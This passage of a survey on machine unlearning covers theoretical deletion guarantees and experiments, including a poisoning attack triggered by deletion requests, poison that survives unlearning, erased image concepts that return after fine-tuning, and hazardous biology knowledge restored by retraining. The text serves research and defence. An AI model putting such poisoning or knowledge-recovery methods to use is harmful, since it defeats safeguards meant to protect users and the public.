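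Allowing approximate deletion hardly changes the lower bounds, which still hold for (ε, δ)-unlearning with ε up to 1 and any constant δ below 1/2. Limiting the number of deletions in advance can reduce the storage needed. For linear classifiers in d dimensions, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, both the star number and the eluder dimension are infinite. But if at most one example will be deleted, the learner only has to store the examples whose individual removal would make the data consistent, and there are at most d + 2 of these. For k deletions the number grows roughly like the k-th power of d, so in ten dimensions it is at most 12 for one deletion and 1,728 for three. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that the learner can't store much less than this, even with tickets.

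### Guarding only against what the system stores

All these bounds come from requiring the result to match retraining on S \ U. Lu and colleagues change this requirement. In their system-aware unlearning, the attacker obtains everything the system holds after the deletion, including the model, any stored examples and any statistics, but not the data that the system has discarded. Let I(S, U) be everything the system holds after training on S and deleting U. For every training set S there must be a subset S′, fixed before anyone knows U, such that for every U and every set F of possible contents

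$$\Pr[I(S,U) \in F] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[I(S' \setminus U, \varnothing) \in F] + \delta,$$

and the same with the two probabilities exchanged. This is stricter than the 2021 definition in one respect, because it also covers the stored statistics. It is weaker in another, because the system only has to look as if it had trained on S′ \ U.

Their main algorithm is for linear classification and uses selective sampling, a technique for learning from a small, well-chosen part of the data. It goes through the T training examples one at a time and keeps an example x only if

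$$x^{\top} A^{-1} x > T^{-\kappa}.$$

The matrix A starts as K times the identity matrix, where K is the number of kept examples that the system should be able to delete, and grows by $xx^{\top}$ with each example the algorithm keeps. The left side is large if few kept examples point in the direction of x. The parameter κ, between 0 and 1, sets how many examples the algorithm keeps. Suppose all inputs are the same vector of length 1, K is 1, T is 10,000 and κ is 1/2. After j kept examples the left side is 1/(1 + j) and the cutoff is 0.01, so the algorithm keeps the first 99 examples, discards the other 9,901, and fits a classifier to the ones it kept.

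Anyone among the 9,901 can leave without changing the system. If ten of the 99 leave, the algorithm subtracts their contributions, leaving a classifier trained on 89. Running the sampler on those 89 alone would keep all of them, so the algorithm satisfies the new definition exactly, with S′ as the original 99. It fails the 2021 definition because retraining on all the remaining data would let ten others take the empty places.

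In general the algorithm keeps $O(dT^{\kappa}\log T)$ examples and a d × d matrix, so for κ below 1 its storage grows more slowly than the dataset. If N is the number of kept examples, its excess test error is at most of order

$$\frac{N \log T + \log(1/p)}{T - B - N},$$

where p is the probability that the bound fails and B counts the examples so close to the boundary that even the best classifier is unsure of them. This holds for up to about $T^{\kappa}/d$ deletions of kept examples, ignoring logarithms and a factor for the width of the borderline zone. A larger κ therefore allows more deletions but costs more storage and accuracy. If people leave at random, most of them were never among the kept examples, and the total number of deletions can be much higher.

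Lu and colleagues tested the algorithm on 249,215 purchase records, deleting 80,000 that all had the same label. It stored 13.1% of the data and took 58 seconds to process the deletions, compared with 579 seconds for exact retraining and 1,174 for SISA. Its accuracy was comparable to that of retraining. SISA had the fastest initial training, at 30 seconds compared with 186.

Lu and colleagues find the stronger attacker unrealistic, and they also argue that the weaker guarantee gives developers a reason to build models on less data. They state a theorem that S′ \ U reveals no more about the deleted examples than S \ U does. But their proof assumes the remaining data come already split into kept and discarded examples, even though the deleted examples can influence that split.

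An example with two people shows the problem. Suppose inputs can point in only two directions, at right angles to each other, K is 1 and the cutoff is 1/2. The algorithm always keeps the first person's record, and keeps the second person's only if it points in a different direction from the first. After the first person withdraws, the system holds either the second record or nothing, so an attacker who already knows the second record can work out which way the first one pointed. The definition permits this even with ε = δ = 0. In a large dataset, one person's record rarely determines whether the algorithm keeps another's, so the leak is probably small for most people and larger for unusual ones. It matters more when the training data are public, because an attacker is then more likely to know the remaining examples.

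### Deleting with nothing but the model

Many practical methods for neural networks store no extra information and work only from the trained model and the forget set. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, proved that such methods cannot always succeed. Suppose the two largest 0-labelled values are 7 and 6 in one dataset and 7 and 2 in another. Both datasets give a threshold of 7. After the 7 is deleted, retraining would give 6 for the first and 2 for the second, but the unlearning algorithm receives the same model and forget set in both cases. Its output therefore has the same distribution in both cases, and that distribution can't be close to both retraining results.

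Support vector machines place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, and for them the two retrained models can be arbitrarily far apart. So no such method can give a finite guarantee for all datasets while also leaving the model roughly unchanged when nobody asks for a deletion, even if it only deletes one example.

The alternative is to store more information in the model itself. For thresholds with N possible values, n training examples and up to m deletions, Radić and colleagues showed that the model must store about m log(N/n) bits about its training data, while ordinary training retains only log(N/n). With 2,000 examples, about two million possible values and up to 1,000 deletions, that is about 10,000 bits instead of 10. They also studied ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line with a penalty on large coefficients, and found a family of datasets on which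 ordinary training always outputs zero. The output therefore retains nothing about the data, although deletion would require storing a number of bits proportional to n.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' bounds depend on the class of rules and count anything the learner stores, whereas these depend on the particular learning algorithm and count only what the model contains. The latter don't rule out forget-only methods, because a model that happened to memorise its whole training set could support any deletion. Large neural networks are known to memorise a good deal, but whether an unlearning algorithm could use what they memorise is an open question. Relying on memorisation would also leave more training data for an intruder to extract.

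### From samples to concepts

Several basic questions are still open. Ghazi and colleagues did not know whether linear classifiers have space-efficient tickets when the task is to output a classifier. Lu and colleagues suggest that an approximate version of their definition might allow faster algorithms. In a talk at MIT in April 2026, Sekhari listed a larger change among his open directions, from unlearning "samples" to unlearning "concepts".

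The definitions of 2021, 2023 and 2025 all start from a list of examples to delete, which a concept such as a painter's style or a method of making a poison doesn't have. Traces of the concept may be spread across thousands of examples that are mostly about something else, and a model may be able to infer it from examples that never mention it. Researchers have run experiments on erasing concepts, but without a forget set U, the remaining data S \ U is undefined, so there is no retrained model to compare the results with.

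## Experiments on trained networks: poisoned data, erased concepts and harmful knowledge

Sekhari's other three papers on unlearning are experimental and concern neural networks, which the 2021 proofs don't cover because they assume convexity. Two of the papers deal with data poisoning, which means altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves.

In *Hidden Poison*, Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker can use a deletion request to trigger a data poisoning attack. The attacker plants two small groups of images in the training set. One group would make the model misclassify a particular target image, but the other masks this effect, so the trained model behaves normally. The attacker later asks for the masking images to be deleted, and the updated model misclassifies the target image.

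Perfect unlearning doesn't prevent the attack. In most of the experiments, the victim retrains from scratch without the mask, as the request requires, and the new model learns from the poison. Any good approximate method is meant to produce the same model.

Di and colleagues tested six network architectures on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. When the poison worked on its own, the mask hid it at least 70% of the time on four architectures and about 30% of the time on the other two. These figures are rough because the researchers typically ran each setting only three to ten times. Seven successes in ten runs, for example, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. But an attacker can try many versions in private and use one that works. A later paper, *Unlearn and Burn*, used malicious deletion requests to cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 3.6%.

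### Deleting known poison

In that attack, nobody asks for the poison itself to be deleted. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) studied requests to delete it in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They gave each unlearning method all the poisoned examples as its forget set, though a real company usually wouldn't know all of them.

They tested eight heuristic methods, which come with no proof that the deleted data's influence is gone. They used two models: ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and GPT-2, a 355-million-parameter language model that they fine-tuned to judge IMDb film reviews. Each method could use up to 10% of the computation spent on the original training or fine-tuning.

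One type of poison lowers accuracy across the board. With 1.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned and ten epochs (passes through the data) of unlearning, the results included:

| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Poisoned, no unlearning | 81.67% |
| Retrained without the poison | 89.24% |
| Gradient descent (more training on the remaining data) | 87.71% |
| SCRUB (a student model selectively imitates the old one) | 85.48% |
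| CFk (more training of the last layers only) | 71.20% |
| EUk (retraining the last layers from scratch) | 49.90% |
| Gradient ascent (reversing the training on the poison) | 10% |

Gradient descent recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy and SCRUB about half. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB "completely fails" against this kind of poison, which seems too harsh given their numbers. The last three methods in the table did more damage than the poison.

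Targeted poison is harder to remove. It leaves general accuracy intact and changes the model's answers only on chosen inputs. Gradient descent typically failed to remove it. Gradient ascent had some success on ResNet-18 but not on GPT-2, and no method dealt with every type of poison.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also devised a test based on harmless poison. Before training, they add random Gaussian noise ξ to a small share of the inputs and keep a record of it. After unlearning, they compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to each original, noise-free input, and then a score

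$$I = \frac{g \cdot \xi}{\sigma \|g\|},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model retains no trace of the noise, the scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Any remaining trace shifts the curve. With a shift of 0.4, for example, 2.7% of the scores exceed a cutoff that only 1% would pass by chance. Some methods reduced the shift, but none removed it on both models.

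Most of the methods had looked successful on a standard membership inference test, which uses the model's loss on an example to predict whether that example was in the training data. At a false positive rate of 1%, this test identifies very few training examples, so passing it means little. A low loss is weak evidence of membership because a good model also has a low loss on many images outside its training data. The noise test checks for a specific pattern that the tester knows in advance. Stronger membership tests exist, but they can require training hundreds of extra models, while the noise test needs one training run.

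Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that the poison survives because it moves the model's parameters further than ordinary examples do, so undoing the move takes more steps than the budget allows. They also suggest that it moves the parameters in directions that clean data don't affect. Suppose a linear model has a parameter b that matters only for poisoned inputs. Training on the poison raises b from 0 to 3, and more training on clean data leaves it there. If the model were instead retrained from 0 on clean data, b would stay at 0.

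They tested both explanations only on linear and logistic regression. But the explanation about directions fits the main results, since gradient descent on clean data worked best against the poison that hurt accuracy on clean data. Both networks are small by today's standards, and the targeted attacks date from 2021 and 2023, so the results may not carry over to current models or newer attacks.

### Methods that do better

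In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), Goel and colleagues had reported that SSD, one of the eight methods, undid some of the harm from manipulated data even when they had identified only a small part of that data. SSD shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the remaining data.

Many unlearning methods use gradient ascent, and Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, explain why it works so badly. If a company deletes 1,000 randomly chosen photographs, a retrained model should still recognise them about as well as any new photographs, because it has learned from similar ones. They prove that the chance of its accuracy on the deleted photographs differing from its accuracy on new ones by more than five percentage points is at most $2e^{-2 \times 1000 \times 0.05^2}$, or about 1.3%. Gradient ascent deliberately makes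 the original model worse on the deleted photographs, which moves it away from the retrained model. In their experiments, gradient ascent mostly either changed the model little or wrecked it.

They mention two newer methods that do better. Georgiev and colleagues' method predicts how the training data affect the model's outputs and comes close to retraining. Mu and Klabjan's method returns to an earlier state of the model and comes with a proof. Both can require a lot of computation. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, by Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, obtains a guarantee by fine-tuning on the remaining data with added noise. In principle, such a guarantee also covers poisoned data if ε is small.

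### Erased concepts that return

Sekhari's third experimental paper, *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024), tests seven methods for erasing concepts, rather than training examples, from Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. The researchers erased 100 celebrities, the character Iron Man, three kinds of object, or unsafe content such as violence and self-harm. They then fine-tuned the model on other images of the same general kind, such as portraits of other celebrities, and prompted it for the erased concept again.

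For version 1.4 of the model, these are the percentages of images in which an automatic classifier found the erased concept, before and after the fine-tuning:

| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0.0 → 35.5 | no result |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
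| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

Iron Man returned less often, in at most 37% of images. In one test with MACE, 20 steps of fine-tuning brought celebrities back.

UCE was the most stable method. It edits the weights that connect words to images, so that a celebrity's name leads to something more general, such as "a person". This suits concepts tied to a name. UCE was also stable on unsafe content, but about two thirds of the images were still unsafe after the erasure, so there was little erased content to bring back. With UCE and three other methods, models sometimes drew an erased object, such as a car, when asked for a permitted one, such as an aeroplane.

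Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the fine-tuning images as seemingly unrelated to the erased concept. This slightly overstates the difference, since portraits of other celebrities have a lot in common with the erased portraits. *The Illusion of Unlearning*, a separate study of text-to-image models, also found that fine-tuning revives erased concepts, even with general or unrelated prompts.

To explain the effect, Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a simple linear model that learns to predict the noise in a noisy image. Suppose erasure has cleared a set of directions C in the model's parameters, and fine-tuning pushes along a set of directions S. They prove that the push back into C is at least

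$$2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma},$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the share of the original image left at noise level t and γ measures the overlap between S and C. If each set is a single direction and the two meet at 80 degrees, √γ is about 0.17, so even nearly perpendicular directions leak. A second bound shows that the same push moves the parameters further when the fine-tuning images vary little in the erased directions. At $\alpha_t = 0.9$, lowering that variance from 1 to 0.01 makes the bound about nine times larger.

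They conclude that any overlap brings back some of the concept. Their bound is weaker, because γ is the smallest overlap over all the directions in S. If one of those directions is perpendicular to C, γ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. The general idea still complements the poisoning results. Poison can survive more training because clean data don't push in its direction, while an erased concept can return because new data push toward it.

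### Removing data and suppressing outputs

The fine-tuning set did not include the erased celebrities, so the model must already have contained the information about their faces. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that people use "unlearning" for two different goals. Removal means eliminating the influence of particular training data on the model's parameters, while suppression means preventing certain content from appearing in its outputs. Sekhari is not among the paper's 37 authors, but his coauthor Seth Neel is.

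Removing data from a model doesn't guarantee that similar outputs will be suppressed, or vice versa. A developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman and retrain from scratch, and the new model might still draw something very like him by combining other things it has learned. An output filter can block such pictures while the model remains able to produce them. Bogen and colleagues also point out that neither approach can control what people do with harmless-looking outputs. They doubt that unlearning will ever be enough for full legal compliance, though they think it may help.

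*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in language models, makes a similar distinction between methods that change a model's weights and methods that intervene while the model is running, for example by altering its input or filtering its reasoning. The second kind preserve general ability but may leave the unwanted knowledge in place, and changing the weights does not guarantee removal either.

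### Does hazardous knowledge leave the weights?

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested this by retraining the model, after unlearning, on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost. They then asked it about other such facts that nobody could guess from the first group. Accuracy on these returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. It should have stayed low if the information had been removed, so the methods had mostly made the facts harder to access. This result applies to facts learned during pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. Unlearning can look more reliable when researchers test it on facts added in later fine-tuning, so benchmarks built that way should be treated with caution.

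Much of the evidence on hazardous knowledge comes from WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. People who have a model's weights can often restore the removed knowledge by training the model further, and *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) found that none of the well-known unlearning methods it tested prevented this.

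Unlearning may fail even without an attacker. According to *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), existing methods fail when someone compresses the model to 4 bits per parameter, a common way to save memory. A plausible reason is that unlearning often changes each parameter only slightly. If it moves a parameter from 0.51 to 0.54 and compression rounds to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.5 and the change disappears. The paper proposes a more durable method but reports tests only on multiple-choice questions.

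Some evidence also suggests that unlearning can last. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested a new method on a seven-billion-parameter language model. After standard unlearning, further training raised the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 26%, about chance, to 51%. The new method prevented this recovery. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and one subject, and earlier claims of durable unlearning have often failed under wider testing.

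Some unlearning methods may be unable to match retraining because of how modern models are trained. Yu found that methods using only gradients computed on the forget set give results that depend on the order of the model's training stages. A method without access to this order can't match retraining in every case.

### Filtering before training

A developer who knows in advance which knowledge is unwanted can use an automatic filter to remove it from the data before training. This amounts to retraining from scratch without the forget set, except that the filter chooses the forget set and the model is never trained on it.

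In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Their main filtering pipeline searched for suspicious terms and sent any document containing several of them to a classifier. It used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. A stricter version used the terms alone and discarded 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

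Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions in WMDP-Bio right, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version that doesn't show the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities did not noticeably suffer. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training.

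A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in its prompt or that it finds with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues partly addressed this by adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous text, but no combination they tried held up in every test. They also tried teaching the model false information about the unwanted subject, but this did not clearly improve on filtering and often raised the model's scores on the hazardous questions.

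*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that developers of leading models increasingly filter their data but have trouble labelling so much text accurately. As an alternative, the paper discusses steering unwanted knowledge into particular parameters during training and then removing those parameters.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. This reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to other abilities. The effect grew with model size, and for their largest models, filtering slowed the learning of medicine 7,000-fold, measured in computation. Filtering also worked despite labelling errors if the model had enough training.

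Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, add active suppression to filtering, again with medicine as the stand-in. Every 50 steps of ordinary training, they take one step of gradient ascent on some of the medical documents that the filter removed. Gradient ascent tends to damage a finished model, but here ordinary training continues and can repair much of the harm. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model:

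| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression thus multiplied the required training by three in the smallest model and by about 20 in the largest. It had side effects on biology, the closest subject the models were meant to retain, but in the largest model these were smaller than with token filtering or unlearning after training.

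The results depended heavily on how the training software handled its running averages of past gradients, which it uses to compute each update. When ordinary training and suppression shared these averages, the model appeared to lose far more medical knowledge than when the averages were separate, but a few steps of further training reversed nearly all of the extra loss. Sharing the averages also did much more damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

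Further training eventually overcame all four approaches, and even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 300 million tokens, a difference that may come from what each study measured. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer specific questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted medical text. A model can probably improve at prediction quickly by picking up the vocabulary and style of medical papers, before it has learned many of the facts. The models also differed greatly in size and training, so the two sets of results don't show how much further training it would take to teach a filtered frontier model something dangerous.
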